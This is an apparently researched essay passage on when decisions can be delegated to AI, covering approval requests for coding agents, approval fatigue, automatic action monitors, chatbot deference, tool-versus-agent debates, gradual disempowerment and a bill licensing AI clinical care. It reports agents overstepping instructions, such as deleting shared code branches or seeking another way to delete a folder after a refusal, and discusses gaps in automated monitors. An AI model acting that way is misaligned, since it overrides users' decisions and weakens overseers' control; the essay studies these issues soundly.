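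Insurance can fill some of the remaining gaps. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and Britain's rules for self-driving cars let an injured person claim from the insurer before blame is settled. An insurer can also charge careless companies more, but a company may prefer to keep paying if that is cheaper than fixing the software. And because an insurer can't apologise for a wrong diagnosis and usually can't explain it, a patient who has been compensated may still want to know why the doctor agreed with the machine.

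## Can people approve or reject the actions of AI agents one by one?

A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis has made one decision, and the patient can ask about it. AI agents are harder to supervise because they carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. An agent asked to tidy up a company's accounts might take hundreds of actions in a morning.

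The usual safeguard is an approval request. The agent proposes a command, a purchase or a message and carries it out only if the user approves. If the user rejects it, the agent stops or tries something else. This is level 5 of the automation scale, repeated at every step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes how the company's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic changed that default for most subscribers in August 2026.

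A refusal can be ambiguous. If you refuse to let an agent delete a folder, it may be unclear whether you object to that command or to deleting the folder at all, and the agent may look for another way to delete it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that tools let people reject either a single action or the whole approach.

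### How many requests can one person read?

Suppose an agent takes an action every 10 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to read a request properly. In an eight-hour day, the person can read 960 requests. An agent that never had to wait for approval would take 2,880 actions in that time, and ten agents would take 28,800.

Agents that need approval have to wait for it. A single agent would spend ten seconds working and 30 seconds waiting, so it would run at a quarter of its normal speed. Two agents would be enough to keep the person reading all day, so adding more would not get more done. Ten agents would get through 960 actions a day between them, about 3% of what they could do without waiting.

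Participants in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) took about 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a person working without breaks could answer about 3,650 requests in an eight-hour day, enough for one agent but not two. But the participants also let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

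### What people do with the requests

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

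An interruption is also an override, so it may come too late to prevent the harm, and it depends on somebody watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. The Tempe crash suggests that few people would watch the screen for that long.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. As with the Polish job centres, the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people read what they approve. A test with planted errors gives better evidence of that.

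Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do programming work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. People in the industry call this approval fatigue.

The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But people may also overestimate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The people interviewed used agents from several companies, so this isn't only a problem with Claude Code.

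### What a request leaves out

Reading every request wouldn't be enough if the requests lacked the information needed to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a command to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. To know what they were approving, the user would have to read the script, which would probably take far longer than 30 seconds.

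*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action is sometimes found outside that action. Suppose a bookkeeper lets an agent save a list of salaries in a shared folder and, an hour later, lets it give a supplier access to that folder. Each request might look reasonable, but together they let the supplier see everyone's salary. A person who judges each action separately could easily miss this, even if they read every request carefully.

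### Asking less often

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking. They propose giving agents standing permission for routine actions that are easy to undo, and having people approve the high-stakes ones. They would also make approval harder when an agent is uncertain or meets something unexpected, perhaps by requiring the person to give a reason. This is a proposal rather than an experiment, but the testers' declining attention supports it.

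Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the term "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, that number depends heavily on when a person has to review their actions. The table compares different review rules for the ten agents and their 28,800 daily actions.

| What the person reads | Items per day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
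| Every action | 28,800 | 240 hours |
| Actions outside a sandbox | 4,608 | 38 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 230 | 1.9 hours |
| A plan for each task | 40 | 3.3 hours |
| A random 1% of actions, afterwards | 288 | 2.4 hours |

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, and the table assumes the same reduction. The figure for irreversible actions uses the 0.8% rate that Anthropic found across its customers' agents. The number of plans assumes 40 tasks a day and five minutes to read each plan.

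People seem to give plans much more attention than single commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to read than a command, and changing it before the work starts takes little effort. Some users who rejected a plan probably wanted only small changes.

But a plan can leave many details unspecified. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete the versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Somebody could easily approve a plan containing the same phrase.

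Limits work even if nobody is paying attention. If a company lets an agent spend no more than £1,000 a day, it can't lose more than £1,000 a day through the agent's payments. A limit of £200 per payment doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could make 50 payments in a day. Limits can also be much looser than they look. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without their approval, and Anthropic found that many of these rules in practice allow almost anything.

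Yan's experiment suggests that people are reluctant to set firm limits. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those 7. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and the share they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

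Most of this difference came from actions people approved when asked, rather than from careless "allow" rules. The second group chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some extra people for the second group only. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group let the assistant do.

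The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, but Yan had sorted the actions into categories by hand. When a language model did the sorting in a separate test, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions makes the workload manageable, but something has to identify those actions. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, and the command may look the same either way. If the agent mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one, the person never sees the request.

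Reviewing actions afterwards suits mistakes that people can undo. A random sample of 1% of actions has only a 1% chance of including any particular mistake, but if the agents make the same mistake 100 times, the chance of including at least one example rises to about 63%. This is useful for finding files in the wrong folder, which people can move back, but less useful for emails, which nobody can unsend.

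A second AI system can also do most of the reviewing. People then get fewer requests for approval, which makes each request a better warning, as with the warehouse robot. Claude Code's "auto mode", now the default on most plans, checks risky types of actions and blocks any that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

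In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so having a person approve every step as well would have added almost nothing. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

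If users hand approval to another AI system, they also have to trust it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents with researchers' proposals and found that the only alternative to constant requests was often an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. Anthropic lets users add actions that auto mode must always block, but they have to think of those actions in advance.

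### Schulman's leash

The AI researcher John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that people be asked about fewer actions but that much more be required of people each time. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he proposes that capable AI systems ask for human approval before any "consequential action", such as a large transaction or firing someone. He calls this a leash, although the AI model would enforce it.

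Before approving an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its pros and cons, not just click "OK". The AI might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them on it. Schulman thinks developers could start building assistants that ask for approval now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website would also help protect its user from scams.

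A quiz would make it much harder to approve something without reading it. But if each approval took ten minutes, a person could manage only 48 in an eight-hour day, or one in every 600 of the ten agents' actions. Approving just the 230 irreversible actions would take 38 hours, so "consequential" would have to cover far fewer actions than "irreversible" does.

The AI requesting approval writes both the lesson and the quiz questions, so someone could get full marks on a misleading explanation. For example, a quiz on the simple explanations in the antidepressant experiment wouldn't have revealed which recommendations were wrong. An independent person or system could write the questions, but that would take even longer.

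The proposal also relies on the AI to recognise which actions are consequential. Some evidence suggests that agents stop more often when they should. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Schulman raises two objections himself. One is that people will feel great pressure to get rid of the leash because it slows things down. Many users already switch off ordinary approval requests. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more changes to their code, so an employer who insisted on a quiz would give up a lot of work.

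His other objection, which he considers more serious, is that regulators will come under pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. He says New York's subway trains, for example, still have conductors because their union lobbied for it. Similar rules in every occupation could remove many of AI's benefits. A rule that covered only certain consequences, such as dismissals or payments above a fixed amount, might do less harm than one that protected a particular job. But somebody would have to decide which consequences counted, and unions and companies would surely lobby over that too.

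Anthropic also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that these would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic would clearly benefit if there were no such rules, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument. Even if a law required a person to click before each of an agent's actions, most of the dangerous ones could still go ahead.

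### Approving everything but deciding little

People can approve every action and still leave most of the judgement to a machine. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who makes the final choice from a shortlist that AI has prepared. Chatbot users may even carry out every action themselves, much as Aja Huang placed the stones on the Go board for the moves AlphaGo selected.

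In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: the chatbot distorting the user's beliefs about reality, the user letting it make their value judgements, and the user letting it take over decisions and actions that should reflect their own values.

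Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

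Some users repeatedly asked an AI what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Others asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether their partner was manipulative, and accepted the AI's judgment. In a small number of conversations, users later regretted what they had sent, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

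These ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users valued or what they did next. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have mistaken many mild cases for moderate ones. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice presumably don't go back and tell it.

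Letting a chatbot decide isn't necessarily harmful, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference by itself as a problem. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email and likes the result has lost nothing. Deference becomes a problem when the message says something the person doesn't mean, or when the chatbot makes a judgement they wouldn't have made.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, but it may be a change in the kind of people who leave ratings. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so they would probably have approved if the chatbot had stopped to ask.

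## Which decisions may be handed to a machine?

A person whose ten AI agents take 28,800 actions a day can't approve each one, so they will delegate most of those decisions whether or not they think about it. They could use either of two opposed principles to decide where to stop delegating. The refusal principle allows a machine to act only if a person could still say no in time. Under the results principle, a machine may act alone wherever people's refusals make results worse.

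The refusal principle allows software to propose a hospital discharge to a doctor, or to announce a payment an hour before making it. But it would forbid software from braking a car at the last moment, when nobody has time to refuse, and so would have ruled out the Volvo system that might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. A system can also satisfy the principle formally without giving people a real chance to refuse, as happened in Poland's job centres.

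The results principle permits the brake. It would also take decisions away from the nine in ten bail judges who did worse than the algorithm, and let the other tenth, who did better, keep theirs. But it works only if someone can measure the results fairly, and employers can make refusals look harmful. Clerks who get three seconds for each case will refuse the wrong recommendations, and their employer can then cite their record as a reason to remove the veto. A fair test would first give the clerks enough time and information.

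It also doesn't settle whose results count. A company may find that managers who refuse to dismiss people reduce its profits, but the people who kept their jobs probably see those refusals much more favorably.

### What authority does to effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper about decisions in companies, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows nothing about the options and signs whatever an employee proposes has formal authority, but the employee has real authority. Many people who approve an AI system's recommendations are in the same position as that manager.

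In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and an employee both look for worthwhile projects but may prefer different ones. If the manager can overrule the employee, she avoids projects she dislikes, but he has less reason to look for any. If she delegates the decision, she gives up that control so that he will search harder.

Suppose a manager finds a project worth 100 to her half the time. Her employee finds one half the time if she can overrule him, and 75% of the time if she can't. Whoever is in charge accepts the other's project if they have none of their own. If his projects are worth 90 to her, she averages 72.5 by keeping control and 80 by delegating. If they are worth 60 to her, she averages 65 by keeping control and 57.5 by delegating.

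An AI system doesn't work harder when its user promises not to interfere, so this reason to delegate mostly disappears. Nor does a supervisor gain from being too busy to check an AI system, as a manager in the model can when employees respond by showing more initiative.

The person working alongside the system still responds to incentives. In the model in Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an employer can give the final decision to an AI, whose choices fit the employer's aims more closely, or to a person, who will then put more effort into finding out which choice is best.

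For example, suppose an AI system decides correctly 90% of the time, or 98% if a doctor has looked for facts that it lacks. The doctor looks in 80% of cases when the decision is theirs, but in only 20% when the system makes the final decision. The decision is then right 96.4% of the time if the doctor decides and 91.6% if the system does. But the doctor may also have preferences that the hospital doesn't share, such as clearing the ward before the weekend. If these preferences turn more than about five decisions in a hundred from right to wrong, the hospital should let the system decide.

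In a model by Athey and colleagues, an employer who needs people's effort may choose to invest less in an AI's reliability, or even adopt a biased AI, because people have little reason to investigate when the machine is nearly always right. A hospital would have trouble explaining that choice to a patient. The argument for leaving authority with a person also requires that the person can find out something useful, which is often possible when treating a patient but hardly ever in chess.

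### Advice that nobody can check

A similar dispute in AI safety concerns whether very capable systems should act at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. A much more powerful AI could likewise report which action best served a goal, its probable results and the alternatives, and leave the decision to people. Karnofsky called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out the action itself.

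Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that such advice can itself be dangerous. Drivers who ask an app for a route know what they are asking for, and will notice if it directs them into a lake. But nobody could check every effect of a plan to cure a disease or restructure an economy. The system would have to choose a few effects to mention out of millions, and choosing well would require an accurate model of what people care about. Advice-only systems were supposed to make it easier to avoid needing such a model.

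Suppose the AI recommends a new drug and explains that it cures 95% of patients. If the drug also makes their grandchildren infertile and the AI omits this, the patients' freedom to refuse it won't help them. The omission doesn't have to be deceptive, since the AI may have no reason to treat the grandchildren as relevant.

So advice isn't safe just because a person carries it out, but it may still be less dangerous than letting the system act by itself. People can take a recommended plan to other experts, try it on a small scale and stop halfway. A system that acts by itself may not leave time for these precautions.

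Advice-only systems may also struggle to compete because waiting for a person to decide takes time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a system that acts will beat one that waits, so companies that insist on waiting will lose business. He also argued that acting makes systems more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem.

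Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, support both points with the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action and has no time to consult anyone in the moments before a crash. They also cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. But AlphaZero learned inside a computer, where a bad move hurt nobody. A system can therefore learn by acting without its developers letting it act freely in the world.

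Branwen's prediction about competition has held up well for software, where agents are now ordinary products and many users turn off approval requests. But the same outcome isn't inevitable everywhere. Elite chess bans engines during play despite their strength, and a government can require a doctor's signature even if it slows hospitals down. However, a single hospital or country that holds back will be at a disadvantage to its rivals.

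### Losing influence one sensible decision at a time

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the point about competition much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and strikes and boycotts will matter less. Votes might also lose much of their force as the institutions that carry out voters' wishes come to depend on machines.

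This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each company delegates because its competitors do, and each delegation may satisfy the results principle easily. Owners whose wealth no longer depends on workers can also use it to buy political influence, and politicians can then weaken the rules that protected workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if every system did roughly what its owner wanted.

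One objection is that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and many own houses and shares. This is somewhat reassuring, but retired people live in countries that still need their children to work, and they have never had to defend their pensions against a government that didn't need its people.

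People could also ask their own AI systems to warn them and protect their interests. If those systems were good enough, they would probably keep everyone from drifting into a future nobody wanted. But a warning doesn't solve a coordination problem. A shopkeeper who learns from their AI that automation is weakening workers everywhere will still go bankrupt if they are the only one who doesn't automate.

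Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone isn't disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To show that disempowerment is permanent, someone has to explain how all of these would stop working. This seems the right standard of proof, and nobody has yet met it. Still, Kulveit and colleagues have found a weakness in the results principle, which applies to each delegation separately and so misses the combined effect of thousands of them.

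### Deciding case by case

One way to combine the two principles is to sort decisions by risk. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI handle low-risk work such as data entry by itself but require supervision for tasks such as moderating content. For surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI could only support a person who made the final decision. But an emergency brake is high-risk too, and it would be useless if it had to wait for a person. We can use risk to judge how careful to be about delegating a decision, but we need other considerations to judge whether delegating it is the safer choice. There are six of these.

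If people can easily undo an action, being able to refuse it beforehand does them little good. A wrong turn delays a driver by a few minutes, but no one can take back a missile that has hit its target.

If a person has no time to refuse what a machine recommends, the only alternatives are to let the machine act alone or to prevent it from acting. The choice depends partly on what happens if the machine does nothing. Somebody may die if a car doesn't brake, but usually nobody dies because a drone doesn't fire. An exception is a ship under missile attack, which may sink if it doesn't fire at the missile.

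People may risk their own interests far more freely than other people's, so when they hand a decision to a machine, it matters who would be harmed by a mistake and whether those people agreed to the risk.

If nobody can measure whether the machine's decisions succeed, nobody can know how often it is right. Without knowing that, people can't apply the veto inequality, and it is hard for them to notice when the machine gets worse.

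A person has a much stronger case for a veto when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The better bail judges and the hotline staff who caught the faulty scores had such information.

Finally, if the operator can't answer for the result, someone else must be able to, such as a manufacturer or a hospital with the power to fix what went wrong.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Time to refuse | Who bears the harm? | Can anyone measure success? | What might a person know that the system doesn't? | Who else can answer? | Should the machine decide alone? |
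|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move, solo game | No, but little is at stake | Minutes | The player | Yes | Almost nothing | Nobody needs to | If the player likes |
| Driving route | Usually | Minutes | Mostly the driver | Speed, but not enjoyment | Their own tastes, a flooded junction | The app's maker, for bad maps | If the driver can still turn off |
| Emergency braking | No | A second or two | Everyone nearby | Yes, from crash records | Rarely anything in time | The manufacturer | Yes |
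| Hospital discharge | Often, at some risk | Hours | The patient | Partly, from readmissions | Whether anyone is at home to help | The hospital | Not yet, except perhaps in routine cases |
| Dismissal from a job | Slowly and partly | Days | The employee | Poorly | An illness, a feud with a manager | The employer | No |
| Lethal strike | Never | Seconds to days | People who never agreed to it | Poorly | That the target is an ambulance | The commander and the state | No |

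One answer can outweigh all the others, so adding them up would be a mistake. Emergency braking is irreversible and endangers people who never agreed to it, but the lack of time is reason enough to hand the decision to a machine, given that the brake has a good record and doing nothing is worse.

The case for letting a machine decide whom to dismiss is weak. A company that dismisses 50 people a year can easily spend a day on each case, and the employee may have an explanation that isn't in any database. The machine would have to be extraordinarily good to justify skipping that review, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that it was, since the company never finds out how well the dismissed employees would have worked.

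The discharge decision is the hardest to judge. Software could probably discharge most patients who have had minor surgery and meet an agreed list of conditions, but a nurse may know that an elderly patient lives alone up four flights of stairs. The hospital could add a question about stairs, but the next patient might have a violent husband, and the list is unlikely ever to cover every such risk.

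### Refusing an action or ending the arrangement

A person who can't refuse each action may still be able to withdraw the delegation, for example by deleting an app, cancelling a contract or suspending a licence. This takes much less attention than approving every action. Greene's view that people remain free while machines decide things for them depends on their being able to withdraw. But by the time they do, the machine has already made at least some of its mistakes.

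If a fault spoils a share *f* of the *n* decisions a system makes each day, and people take *T* days to notice and switch it off, the system will make *nfT* bad decisions. With 1,000 decisions a day, a fault that spoils 5% of them and a delay of 15 days, it will make 750. If each is a misfiled invoice that costs £20 to correct, fixing them all will cost £15,000, which may well be less than paying people to check every invoice. The same number of errors in a system that wrongly stops families' benefits would leave 750 families without money they are owed.

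So the power to withdraw can replace the power to refuse when single mistakes are small or fixable and someone watches the results closely enough to keep *T* short. It can't do so for a lethal strike, because even one mistake is unacceptable. It also works badly when the people who can withdraw the delegation aren't the people it hurts. The families in the example can't switch off the software, and the officials who can may not hear from them for weeks.

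People must also have another way to make the decision if they stop using the system. When England's government abandoned its exam algorithm, it still had the teachers' predictions. A hospital that has let an AI system read its scans for ten years may have no radiologists left who can take over. It would still be allowed to cancel the contract, but it could no longer manage without the system. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a whole society could lose the ability to withdraw in the same way.

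Keeping the ability to withdraw a delegation costs money, because staff have to do some of the work by hand to stay in practice and the organisation needs copies of its data in a form another system can read. An organisation that calls its delegation revocable ought to test this by revoking it for a day, as in a fire drill.

### A licence to treat patients without a doctor

American state legislatures now face this choice in medicine. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would let states license companies to treat patients through AI. At the bill's highest level of autonomy, the system could diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, other than controlled substances such as opioids, without a person supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*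 (2026), another essay by the physician Azra Bihorac.

The argument for the bill is mostly that patients lack good alternatives. Rural hospitals are closing and patients wait dangerously long for specialists, so the Cicero Institute counts delay as a harm that is already happening. This argument is strong because an AI system doesn't have to match the best doctors to be worth having if a patient would otherwise see nobody.

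A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. To get a full licence, it would have to show that its system did at least as well as human practitioners. The state could limit where the company worked and how many patients it took, or have physicians review a set number of cases before the system worked alone. But the limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to many of the sickest patients, or to people in areas short of doctors, if a physician referred them and they consented.

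The bill largely replaces the doctor's power to refuse each action with the state's power to withdraw the licence. The state could suspend a company whose results got worse, but the bill requires performance reports only once a year. If a system treated 200 patients a day and a fault made 1% of its decisions wrong, it could make 730 bad decisions between reports. Companies would also have to report serious harm and near misses, which should expose the worst faults sooner, but a slightly wrong dose given to thousands of people might go unreported because no one recognises it as an incident.

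Before a fully autonomous system treats patients, they must acknowledge that it works without routine human oversight and that they may go to a human practitioner at any time. Patients have a better claim to refuse than a doctor does, but they are usually worse at spotting a wrong diagnosis. They may also have to wait months to see a doctor, because the bill is meant for places with too few of them.

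The same shortage makes the licence hard to withdraw. The bill would require each company to have a plan for closing down, which must transfer patients' records to a new custodian within 72 hours and include insurance for later claims. The plan wouldn't have to name anyone who would treat the patients.

It also makes the rules hard to tighten. Any new rule that materially restricted these services would need the votes of six of the nine members of an advisory board, so four could block it. If the state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, or 120 in some cases, the company would automatically get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements. Patients would then bear the burden of a delay they didn't cause.

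The company would at least answer for mistakes, because it would owe patients a professional duty of care and carry malpractice insurance. But the bill caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Companies would also have to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. The requirement exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's large language model, which many of these systems would presumably use.

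Doctors' organisations have mostly opposed the idea. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces another AMA policy, which opposes licensing AI as a physician. The teachers' and nurses' union AFT reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that nurses and physicians fear the bill would weaken patient protections and erode patients' relationships with the people who care for them.

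The AMA's governance framework of October 2026 leaves more room for AI. As Nonalgorithmic quotes it, "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." According to a footnote, a licence would authorise a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. The framework therefore seems to accept that AI may take over some clinical functions, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on autonomous decisions. Both the framework and the Cicero bill make autonomy depend on performance, so they are closer than the argument over the word "licence" suggests.

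Bihorac objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation, while the bill's licence binds a company. Each company must name a physician as its medical director, but that physician would not automatically be liable for what the system did. This matters more to patients who want an explanation than to those who want compensation, because an insured company can probably pay more than a doctor.

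Both sides have money at stake. The bill states that regulation should not protect the economic interests of existing professions, and doctors stand to lose work to these systems. Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies' interests.

Other authorities are moving in the opposite direction. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that states, including Maine and Arizona, continued to restrict autonomous clinical decisions in 2026. In December the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The Cicero bill, by contrast, would bar a state's medical board from restricting a licensed AI service at all.

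The six considerations would support a narrower licence. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets is repetitive, a doctor can usually correct a mistake at the next check, and readings taken at home show whether the treatment is working. Utah already has an automated programme for refilling prescriptions. Delegating the diagnosis of new chest pain is much harder to justify, because an error may be fatal and a doctor in the room might notice something the patient never typed. If no doctor is within reach, though, the case is more like that of the emergency brake, and letting the system act alone may be the best option.

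A state could keep a realistic power to withdraw licences by making each company show which doctors would take over its patients. In a county with no doctors, no company could do this. The state would then have to decide whether an AI provider it can't practically shut down is still better than no provider.
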